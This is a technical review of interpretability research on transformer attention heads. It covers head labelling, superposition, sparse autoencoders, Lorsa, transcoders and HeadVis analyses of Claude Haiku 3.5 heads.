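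Pinier and colleagues compared the similarities between patterns, because a vector inside a model can't be compared directly with a brain wave. Eight patterns make 28 pairs, and for each pair they measured how much the average brain wave differed between the two patterns and how much a head's average output differed. A head's brain score is the rank correlation between these two lists of 28 numbers.

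They also gave every head two other scores. The patching score measures how much the head's output helps restore the right answer in a scrambled prompt, as in the search for function-vector heads. The concept score measures how consistently the head's output reflects the pattern when the prompt switches between English words, German words and symbols, or between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

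Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores, with an average correlation of 0.017 across 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Pinier and colleagues then removed heads in the order ranked by each score and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss compared with random heads | Share of heads removed at that point |
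|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept scores | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain scores | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the heads that resemble brain activity did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so these heads do contribute. But the brain score is a poor way to find the heads that the models depend on. The patching score has the same advantage as in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, because it selects heads for their effect on the answer. The concept score ignores the answer, which makes it a fairer comparison, and it also did better than the brain score.

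Many of the top brain-scoring heads had one of two attention profiles. Repetition heads attend to the repeated items, such as the As in AAABAAA, and novelty heads attend to the item that occurs only once. In all 17 models, the novelty heads' attention correlated with where people looked. Yet removing novelty heads first never lowered accuracy by over 0.3 points more than random removal did, and it usually lowered accuracy less. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 800 heads that best fit the novelty profile lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%.

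An attention profile can therefore recur in every model and match human behaviour, yet reveal little about what a head contributes. However, the comparison with random heads is weakened by the fact that they came from different layers. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, Pinier and colleagues compared the effects of removing 130 novelty heads and 130 repetition heads from roughly the same layers. Accuracy fell by 15 points without the novelty heads and by 5.5 without the repetition heads. Removing novelty heads may therefore seem harmless partly because of the layers they are in. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that other heads may also compensate for the missing ones.

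The match with human gaze also has two possible explanations. In five of the eight patterns, the item that occurs only once is the right answer, so people and novelty heads may both be attending to it either because it is the answer or because it occurs only once.

### Retrieval heads and HydraHead

Retrieval heads fetch a specific detail from earlier in a long text. Researchers usually test for them by hiding a "needle", such as a random number, in thousands of tokens of unrelated text and asking the model for it. Only a few heads in a layer contribute much to the right answer. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference between heads to make a model run more efficiently.

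Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. With linear attention, such as the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.8-27B, computation grows only in proportion to the length, but the model keeps a running summary of fixed size, which loses exact details. Most hybrid models use ordinary attention in some layers and linear attention in the rest. HydraHead mixes the two within a layer and keeps ordinary attention for the heads that retrieval depends on.

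Tan and colleagues find these heads by activation patching. They make pairs of prompts that differ only in the hidden answer, for example one number in place of another of the same length. They then patch one head's output from the second prompt into the first, holding later attention outputs fixed. If m is the logit difference between the two answers, the head's importance is

(m on the first prompt − m after the patch) / (m on the first prompt − m on the second prompt)

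If the value is 8 on the first prompt, 4 after the patch and −8 on the second prompt, the importance is (8 − 4)/(8 − (−8)), or 0.25. Path patching then finds the earlier heads that feed the important ones. Each head's score is the larger of its two effects, multiplied by the share of retrieval tasks on which the head passes a threshold of 0.01.

They applied this to Qwen3-1.7B, using 40 pairs of prompts. The top 25% of heads kept ordinary attention, and the rest switched to Gated DeltaNet. They then trained the model further to adapt it to the change. The table compares this model with one in which the same fixed quarter of the heads in every layer kept ordinary attention.

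| Test | Fixed quarter of each layer | Heads chosen by patching |
|---|---|---|
| Single-key retrieval, 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | 85.6 | 98.7 |
| Single-key retrieval, 64,000 to 256,000 tokens | 62.6 | 81.7 |
| Multi-key retrieval, 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Multi-key retrieval, 64,000 to 256,000 tokens | 13.7 | 25.9 |
| Harder reasoning and knowledge tests | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| Easier language tests | 62.6 | 62.7 |

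Choosing the heads by patching improved retrieval by 11 to 19 points and the other tests by at most 3, as one would expect of heads labeled "retrieval". Some of the gain may come from the choice of layers, because the selected heads are concentrated in the deeper ones. But an uneven distribution alone does not help. The model did worse when Tan and colleagues picked heads at random from the whole network than when they used a fixed quarter of the heads in each layer.

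### Whether a useful label is a correct one

HydraHead works well for its purpose, which requires only a good ranking of heads. The long-context tests use the same types of task as the five retrieval tasks used to choose the heads, though at much greater lengths. The results show that the chosen heads are the right ones to keep for finding needles, but not that this is all they do. On ordinary text, a narrow label can cover only part of a head's behaviour. The training after the switch also makes the results harder to interpret, as it did in Voita and colleagues' pruning experiments.

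Labels can also help reduce offensive output. Basile and colleagues reversed 32 heads of Mistral-7B that they had selected with a list of toxic words. This reduced toxic replies by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another, while reversing random heads raised them by 13% on the first set and lowered them by 5% on the second. Words left off the list also became rarer, so the heads affect more than the listed words. The simpler selection method, whose heads had not been specific to countries in the trivia test, also reduced toxic replies, by 29% and 32%. A set of heads can evidently be useful for control even when the method that picked it is not very precise.

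Ma and colleagues tried to improve models by pushing the outputs of the calculation heads in the direction that had distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. On the 100 word problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 82 correct answers to 84, and Qwen3-4B from 91 to 92. Doing the same with the semantic-understanding heads gave 84 and 93. Ma and colleagues reasonably suggest that word problems need both functions. But if heads with either label help equally, the improvement is not evidence that the labels are correct.

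## Behaviours spread across several heads

Two heads could each supply half of a behaviour and share a dozen others in the same way. Labels such as "retrieval" and "calculation" don't describe this well, because they assign a behaviour to particular heads. Some researchers therefore look for a layer's behaviours first and then ask which heads produce them.

### Features and superposition

Their methods come from the study of features, which are directions that each represent one property of the text. If all features had to be at right angles, a 768-number vector in GPT-2 small could represent at most 768 of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more by letting the directions overlap, which does little harm if few features are active at once.

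Three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are.

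A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the overlapping vectors. For a vector x, it computes the activity of feature i as f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i). It then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive on any given token. Researchers choose λ and the number of features, which is usually many times the length of x. The objective does not mention meaning. People, or another language model, describe each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

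### Skip-trigrams and a false start

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* proposed that heads might be in superposition too, with a layer holding more attention behaviours than it has heads. The evidence came from one-layer models trained on skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4".

A single head cannot follow both this rule and "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5", for the same reason that a head promoting "keep at bay" also promotes "keep in bay". When the training data contained more of these incompatible rules than the model had heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads.

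Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) cast doubt on this interpretation. Two heads turn out to be enough for a large number of such rules, with no errors at all:

| Current token | Is there an earlier 0? | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | raises 4 | attends to 0 and writes nothing | raises 4 |
| 1 | no | raises 4 | attends to 1 and lowers 4 | nothing |
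| 2 | yes | raises 5 | attends to 0 and writes nothing | raises 5 |
| 2 | no | raises 5 | attends to 2 and lowers 5 | nothing |

Some researchers compare this kind of cancelling pair with GPT-2 small's negative heads. Trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head taking a subset of the rules. But the solution does not depend on fitting many behaviours into few heads, so it looks more like ordinary cooperation than superposition. A behaviour that seems spread across two heads may just be part of an algorithm that researchers have not recognised yet.

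### Five behaviours in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model in which the researchers know the true behaviours because they create them. The model has five imaginary heads, each with a fixed, random OV circuit and a new random attention pattern for every sample. Most entries in both the circuits and the patterns are zero. The correct output is the sum of the five heads' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

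A smaller model with two heads then has to reproduce this output. It receives the five attention patterns and learns how much of each to mix into each of its two heads. It mixes the five OV circuits in the same proportions. Each behaviour i therefore has a pair of numbers, m_i, for its share in the two heads. If A_i is the behaviour's attention pattern, W_i its OV circuit and X the residual stream, with one row per token, multiplying out the two heads gives

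output before the ReLU = Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) A_i X W_j

The terms with i = j are the five behaviours, and their factors should be 1. The other terms are interference, in which the model attends according to one behaviour but copies according to another. Their factors should be 0, but they can't all be, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. If the five pairs had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, the factor would be 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the rest.

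Interference on this scale is tolerable only if it rarely affects the output. A sparse OV circuit reads only a few entries of each vector, so there is often nothing for it to copy at a position that another behaviour attends to. Consistent with this, when Anthropic plotted the five pairs from a trained model, their arrangement strongly resembled that of features in superposition. There tended to be no sign of superposition when the OV circuits were dense.

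The toy model shows that attention superposition can be useful, but its two heads, unlike real ones, receive ready-made attention patterns and can mix them with negative weights. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as they would a colleague's preliminary experiments.

### Crediting features to heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for behaviours spread across several heads in trained language models, mainly GPT-2 small. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, taken before the output matrix, into one vector of 768 numbers. They trained an autoencoder on this vector because separate autoencoders for each head would miss features that several heads produce together.

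Every feature direction then has 12 slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

share of head k in feature i = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

If one slice has length 0.9, another 0.3 and the rest 0, the shares are 75% and 25%. These shares come from the autoencoder's weights and are the same for every text. To find which heads activate a feature in a particular text, Kissane and colleagues split the feature's activity before the ReLU into a sum of one term per head.

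Some features come almost entirely from one head. In a small two-layer model, one feature is active when "board" should come next by induction, and a single induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in its activity. Another feature in the same layer is active inside questions that start with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely, but several heads each account for more than 10% of its variance. Together, these heads mostly copy information from the word "Which", and that information explains over 95% of the variance when the feature is strongly active.

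Describing the "Which" behaviour from any one of these heads would miss part of it. But the feature shows only that heads share a behaviour. Superposition also requires the layer to have more behaviours than heads, and a layer with fewer behaviours than heads could still use three heads for one behaviour.

Heads that seem to share a behaviour may also turn out to differ. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and the autoencoder features with the largest shares in each suggested that head 5.5 continues a sequence after one matching token, while head 5.1 usually does so only after at least two. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without the autoencoder. In passages of ordinary text with two matching tokens, they replaced the earlier one with a random token. Head 5.1's average attention to the token predicted by induction fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

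They also surveyed all 144 heads by reading the ten features in which each head had the largest share.

| Top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| More varied | 118 |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. They checked this for one of them, head 10.2, by ablation. Removing it hurt both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head in its layer did.

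The 90% figure depends on how broadly one describes a role. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general topic of the text, but the topics are unrelated, so the annotator counted the head as polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be said to have one role, tracking context. Accepting one or two exceptions would lower the share of polysemantic heads to 85%.

### Thousands of narrow heads

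An attention-output feature describes what a layer writes but not why the heads attended where they did. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to capture both by replacing the whole layer with a much larger one called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention).

Each Lorsa head has queries and keys like an ordinary head, but its value is a single number, and it writes in only one direction. If it gives 0.8 of its attention to a position with value 3 and 0.2 to a position with value 0.5, its activation is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5, and it writes 2.5 times its direction. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output, because all other activations are set to zero.

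| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of queries and keys | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Lorsa receives the same input as the original layer, and training minimises the mean squared difference between their outputs. In tests with different starting weights, it left 11 to 12% of the variance in the original output unexplained. Its errors tend to occur on the same tokens as those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, so the unexplained part may include behaviours that neither method can represent.

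Many Lorsa heads perform a narrower version of a known behaviour. One in Pythia-160M does induction only for the word "you", and two of the original model's induction heads contribute almost equally to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, three Lorsa heads fetch the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the heads must be read together to identify the number.

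To measure how often behaviours are spread out, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. Their paper gives two different answers. The main text says that about 25% of the Lorsa heads are spread across several original heads, whereas the appendix says about half:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
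| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| More than 3 | about 1/8 |

The appendix gives the full distribution, so its figure seems more reliable. The 25% figure would be consistent with it if it counted only Lorsa heads spread across three or more original heads. The cut-off also affects the count, since a Lorsa head that gets 85% from one original head and 15% from another counts as spread across two.

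Lorsa heads are not fully independent either. Groups of 64 or 128 share the same queries and keys, because giving each head its own small queries and keys made the reconstruction much worse. Most Lorsa heads are also inactive. Lorsa was meant to make circuits easier to trace, but He and colleagues failed in their early attempts to find pairs of heads that combine through queries or keys, as a previous-token head and an induction head do.

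### Multitoken transcoders

Researchers at Anthropic had also tried training a wide replacement layer. They found some interpretable heads but could not solve the problems they had in training it, as Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported in April 2025. They turned to multitoken transcoders, which reuse the original layer's attention patterns. Each feature has three parts:

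- An encoder detects the feature at the position where the information starts.
- A list of weights, one per original head, mixes the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern that moves the feature to other positions.
- A decoder writes the feature's direction at the position where it arrives.

The list of weights allows a direct test for superposition. Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features, and the features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The single-head version is a special case of the first, so it could hardly have done better, but the gap is large. They consider this result moderate evidence for attention superposition.

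One test by He and colleagues suggests less sharing. They copied the original heads' query and key matrices into Lorsa and froze them, so each Lorsa head had to use one original head's attention pattern. The unexplained variance rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. The results may be compatible, because a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in how many active features a method needs. Still, most of a layer's output can apparently be rebuilt from pieces that each follow a single head's pattern.

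Jermyn and colleagues also report that behaviours are spread across layers. A single autoencoder trained on the heads' value vectors from layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both layers compute their values from the same residual stream. A property present from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in both sets of values, and separate autoencoders would have to represent it twice even if the heads in the two layers did unrelated things with it.

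A transcoder inherits its attention patterns from the original model, so it can show which heads move a piece of information but not why they attend to it. In a multiple-choice question, for example, it can't explain how the model selects which answer to attend to, which is the interesting step. Lorsa learns its own queries and keys, so it can address this in principle, but groups of heads share them, which makes them harder to interpret.

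### Do the units belong to the model?

All these methods divide a layer into units, and the number of units depends partly on the method. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues picked out 586 features in which one induction head had a share of at least 60%. Of these, 450 passed a test for induction on a particular token, compared with 3 of 500 control features. These could be counted as 450 behaviours or as a single behaviour, continuing repeated sequences, that the autoencoder has split by token. Each Lorsa head can write in only one direction, so Lorsa splits broad behaviours in the same way.

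Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size of behaviour by grouping transcoder features that mix the original heads in similar proportions. They expected many small groups for simple rules and a few large ones for general copying. Instead, the group sizes varied smoothly from small to large. If behaviour has no natural unit, whether a layer has more behaviours than heads depends on how finely one counts.

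Readable features are not enough to show that a unit is real, either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. A language model then described each sampled feature and used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature.

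In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially in the larger models. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared. This may be because text is sparse, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. An autoencoder can then find a feature for a single word, which is easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing.

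However, most features in random models were active on only one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to use autoencoders, but with comparisons to random models and better measures of abstractness.

They did not study heads, but the same problem applies here. He et al. found that descriptions of Lorsa heads scored about as well as descriptions of autoencoder features, but neither such a score nor a unit's spread across heads is enough to show that training produced the unit. In a layer with random weights, every head would pass on a random mixture of the information in the tokens, so a property of a token would leave traces in all the heads. Some of the spread in a trained layer may likewise come from heads that never specialised.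 Running Lorsa on a copy of the same model with random weights would show how much of the spread comes from training.

The most convincing studies use a feature only to form a hypothesis, then test it on the model itself. The experiment on heads 5.1 and 5.5 did this, as did the work showing that GPT-2 small's name circuit depends on whether a name came before or after "and". Both findings would hold even if the autoencoder's features turned out to be artefacts.

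### Making heads differ

Researchers can also try to keep heads distinct during training, rather than untangling them afterwards. For example, a penalty proposed in 2018 adds a term to the training objective that favours differences between heads. This doesn't ensure that each head has a clear role. Two heads can attend to different words, or produce outputs in different directions, while each carries out a mixture of unrelated behaviours.

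A more drastic approach is to change the architecture. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream into two running totals, one that only attention updates and one that only the feed-forward layers update. They also divided the vectors into one slice per head. In the strictest form of attention, a head takes its values from its own slice of the attention stream and writes back to the same slice, so the heads' outputs cannot blend. In a looser form, the heads exchange information through a small table of weights. With six heads, the table has 36 numbers, which researchers can read directly.

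Kerce and Fox tested the design on small models with six layers, trained on school materials.

| Connections between heads | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| Through a table of weights | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or feed-forward layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

If the loss is in nats, as is usual, an increase of 0.06 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 6% less probability, and an increase of 0.20 means about 18% less. These figures leave out the effect of splitting the stream, because all four models have a split stream. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. The two experiments used different vocabularies and amounts of training, but together they suggest that even the version with the table of weights has a loss about 6% higher than an ordinary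 transformer's.

The benefit of this is less clear. Kerce and Fox measured how much the heads' average attention patterns differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The score rose from 0.42 with four heads to 0.85 with sixteen, and the loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80. But all the models in this comparison used the table of weights, so the rise reflects the number and width of the heads, not the restricted wiring. The score also measures only where heads attend.

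Separate slices make it easier to trace what each head contributed, but they do not isolate the heads completely. Queries and keys still read every slice of both streams, so where one head attends can depend on what all the earlier heads wrote. A head that writes only to its own slice can also use that slice for several unrelated behaviours.

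## Heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 examined on ordinary text

Researchers often find a head by studying one task and then name it after that task. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, for example, was named a "negative name mover" before a study of ordinary web text showed that it suppresses copying in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of check on four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a tool for this, also called HeadVis, that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and can break a single attention score down into the features that produced it.

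### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Anthropic researchers needed to break down attention scores because their earlier method showed what information the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. That method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), explains a model's prediction on one prompt with an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much each feature adds to later ones. To keep these effects linear, the method freezes the attention patterns at their values from the original run, so the graph doesn't show how those patterns were formed.

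Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the first "Sally" directly to the prediction. This explains very little, because it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad". On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options and skips the step in which the model picks out 1945. They write that this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

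### An attention score as a sum of feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled this gap four months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They use the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is bilinear in the vectors at the two positions, so doubling either vector doubles the score. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position.

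Write f_a(i) for the strength of feature a at position i, and d_a for its direction. Leaving the scaling aside, the score that a head gives to position j from position i is

score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_a^T W_Q^T W_K d_b)

plus some terms for constants and for whatever part of the two vectors the features fail to reconstruct. The bracket depends only on the head's weights and measures how well feature a in a query matches feature b in a key. Kamath and colleagues call the method QK attribution. It lists the products in order of size.

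One of their prompts is the same text with an aunt called Mary Sue. It breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", and Haiku adds "Sue". Suppose that two features are active at the second "Mary" and two at "Sue". With invented numbers, the score could break down like this:

| Feature at "Mary" (query) | Feature at "Sue" (key) | Strengths | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | "token after Mary" | 2 × 3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
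| "Mary" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | 2 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | "token after Mary" | 1 × 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | 1 × 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The total score is 6.3. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real model, with two strong matches and weak cross terms. It requires at least two dimensions. If a head had only one number per query and key, each term would be a query number times a key number, so if both matches were nonzero, the cross terms would be nonzero too. Kamath and colleagues also call this picture a dramatic oversimplification, since other pairs contribute to the score. For example, a constant part of the query matches features for names in general, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

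They tested the account on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They chose the 3 to 10% of heads that carried the most information between the relevant tokens, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from those heads' key inputs. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. With the attention patterns of all the other heads frozen, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate for the change, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

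QK attribution also turned up heads that nobody had been looking for. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads turned "Yes" into "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Checking whether two things fit may be a fairly general role for these heads, though two kinds of question are not much evidence for it.

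The method explains attention scores, which the softmax then converts into attention weights. If a pair of features adds 4.8 to the score of every position, the softmax cancels the addition and the attention pattern doesn't change, but the pair would still come first in the list for any one position. Explaining why a head attends to "Sally" may therefore require looking at the scores of the other words too, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important differences. The lists are also long, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 products.

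### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues started with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier match. They ranked Haiku's heads by how strongly each one attends, in ordinary text, from a repeated token to the token after its previous occurrence. Heads in early layers mostly matched identical tokens. Some heads in the middle layers made looser matches, such as a word with its translation or opposite, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

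In a poem, one of these heads attends strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The pair of features that contributes most to this attention is "-ea sound at line end" in the query and "newline after an 'ee' sound" in the key. The head matches more loosely than an ordinary induction head, but its OV circuit has the same effect, making the token it attends to, here a line break, more likely to come next.

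A score that counts only identical tokens misses this behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt ranked heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, so their ranking would miss it too. Luger and colleagues do not report how often the head attends between rhyming words. The endings of "gleam" and "dream" match in both spelling and sound, so testing pairs that match only in sound, such as "gleam" and "theme", or only in spelling, such as "bead" and "dead", would show which of the two matters.

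### Line widths, split words and years

The second head comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The study wrapped prose passages at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted line breaks in the right places. To do this, the model has to compute the line width, track the number of characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. This head, in an early layer, attends from each line break to the one before it and, with help from heads in the previous layer, computes the line width.

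Luger and colleagues found that this head does two other things on ordinary text. The model splits some long words into pieces, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the later piece to the earlier one. The model also splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into a 1 and a three-digit number, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". These three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

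To check whether the head itself treats the three cases differently, they took the token pairs for which it wrote the longest output vectors. They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs for those pairs using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots.

Luger and colleagues use such plots only to suggest hypotheses. Two clusters of queries can be far apart in a direction that no key uses, and then the difference doesn't affect attention. Two behaviours can also look identical because they differ in a direction that the plot leaves out. The plots include only the longest outputs, so they would miss a behaviour that the head carries out weakly.

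Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. When they put every year into the same sentence in turn, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The rule "attends to the earlier piece of the same word" would cover the head's behaviour on both "interpretability" and "1776", but it doesn't explain the cutoff, because the model splits 1990 in the same way as 1776.

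Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had shown this cut-off. In single examples, the attributions matched "current token is 1" with a feature for the three-digit number, which seemed to cover the whole range up to 1999. A researcher who based the description on those examples would have predicted the wrong behaviour for 1990.

Unlike a polysemantic neuron, a polysemantic head need not involve superposition. A neuron adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, in varying amounts. If it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers cannot distinguish the two from its output alone. A head can write information about years in one direction and about line widths in another, so later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head works this way or shares its behaviours with other heads.

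### Answers and other relevant content

Kamath and colleagues found the third head when they returned to the question about World War II. At the last token, where the model has to give a letter, a feature that signals an upcoming multiple-choice answer matches a "correct answer" feature at 1945, and the head copies that option's letter. Moving the "correct answer" features from one option to another changed the model's answer. They could not find out how the model identifies the correct answer, because the parts of the vectors that their features fail to reconstruct hid the information coming from other tokens.

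The name "answer selection head" poorly describes what the head does on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. This was expected, because such questions are a small part of the data, but Luger and colleagues got only a vague idea from the examples of what else the head does. Plots of its queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

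QK attributions were more informative. In a prompt about classifying a text's sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head again matched a key feature marking some content as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model is about to produce it, then copied that content. Luger and colleagues therefore suggest that the head retrieves whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention.

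However, the features involved differ each time. The query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one general behaviour or many separate ones that happen to look alike.

To decide between these, they passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. A key matrix can do this even to features that are unrelated in the residual stream. For example, if two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the key matrix adds the two entries, both features become the number 1, and the head treats them the same. The features that ended up closest to "correct answer" were nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream, but they also marked relevant content of some kind. In the same test on a year feature in the line-width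 head, the closest features were all about years.

The dictionary contains 10 million features and a head's keys have far fewer dimensions, so some unrelated features are bound to end up close together. The result is still informative because the neighbours share a theme. But the theme is loose, and people who expect to find relevant content will probably find it in many features.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single role, but they say they are not fully convinced. They have looked at only a handful of examples and have not surveyed the head systematically. A more serious problem is that they have no description of the role precise enough to test. If they had one, they or a language model could check every example and note the exceptions. "Retrieves relevant content" excludes very little, so the fact that all the examples so far fit it is weak evidence.

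In an earlier study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues described some heads of a much larger model more precisely and found where their description failed. They studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, answers multiple-choice questions. Some heads attend from the last token to the letter of the correct answer. For each of these heads, the researchers could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the answers worse. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's position in a list.

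Contrary to this guess, the compressed heads worked less well when the options had other labels. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, they recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the digits 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute at all, although the whole model was also poor at this version of the task. The heads must therefore use something specific to the letters A to D as well as the position in the list.

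### Countries and cities that do not belong to them

The fourth head, in a middle layer, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. It does not always link names that belong together. It attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his time with the Nets. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to the only non-European country in a list.

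The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

The head's weights suggest how this works. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, subtracted the averages, and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. On average, a country's query had a similarity of −0.47 with its own cities' keys and 0.01 with other cities' keys. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

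The head therefore seems to find the foreign city by ruling out the others. Suppose it gives a score of −2 to each of four Spanish cities and 0 to a French one. Ignoring other tokens, the French city gets 1/(1 + 4 × 0.135), or 65%, of the attention, even though nothing about it matches the query. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. It lowers attention scores, whereas copy suppression in GPT-2 small lowers the probability of a word. Luger and colleagues do not describe what the fourth head writes after attending to the foreign city.

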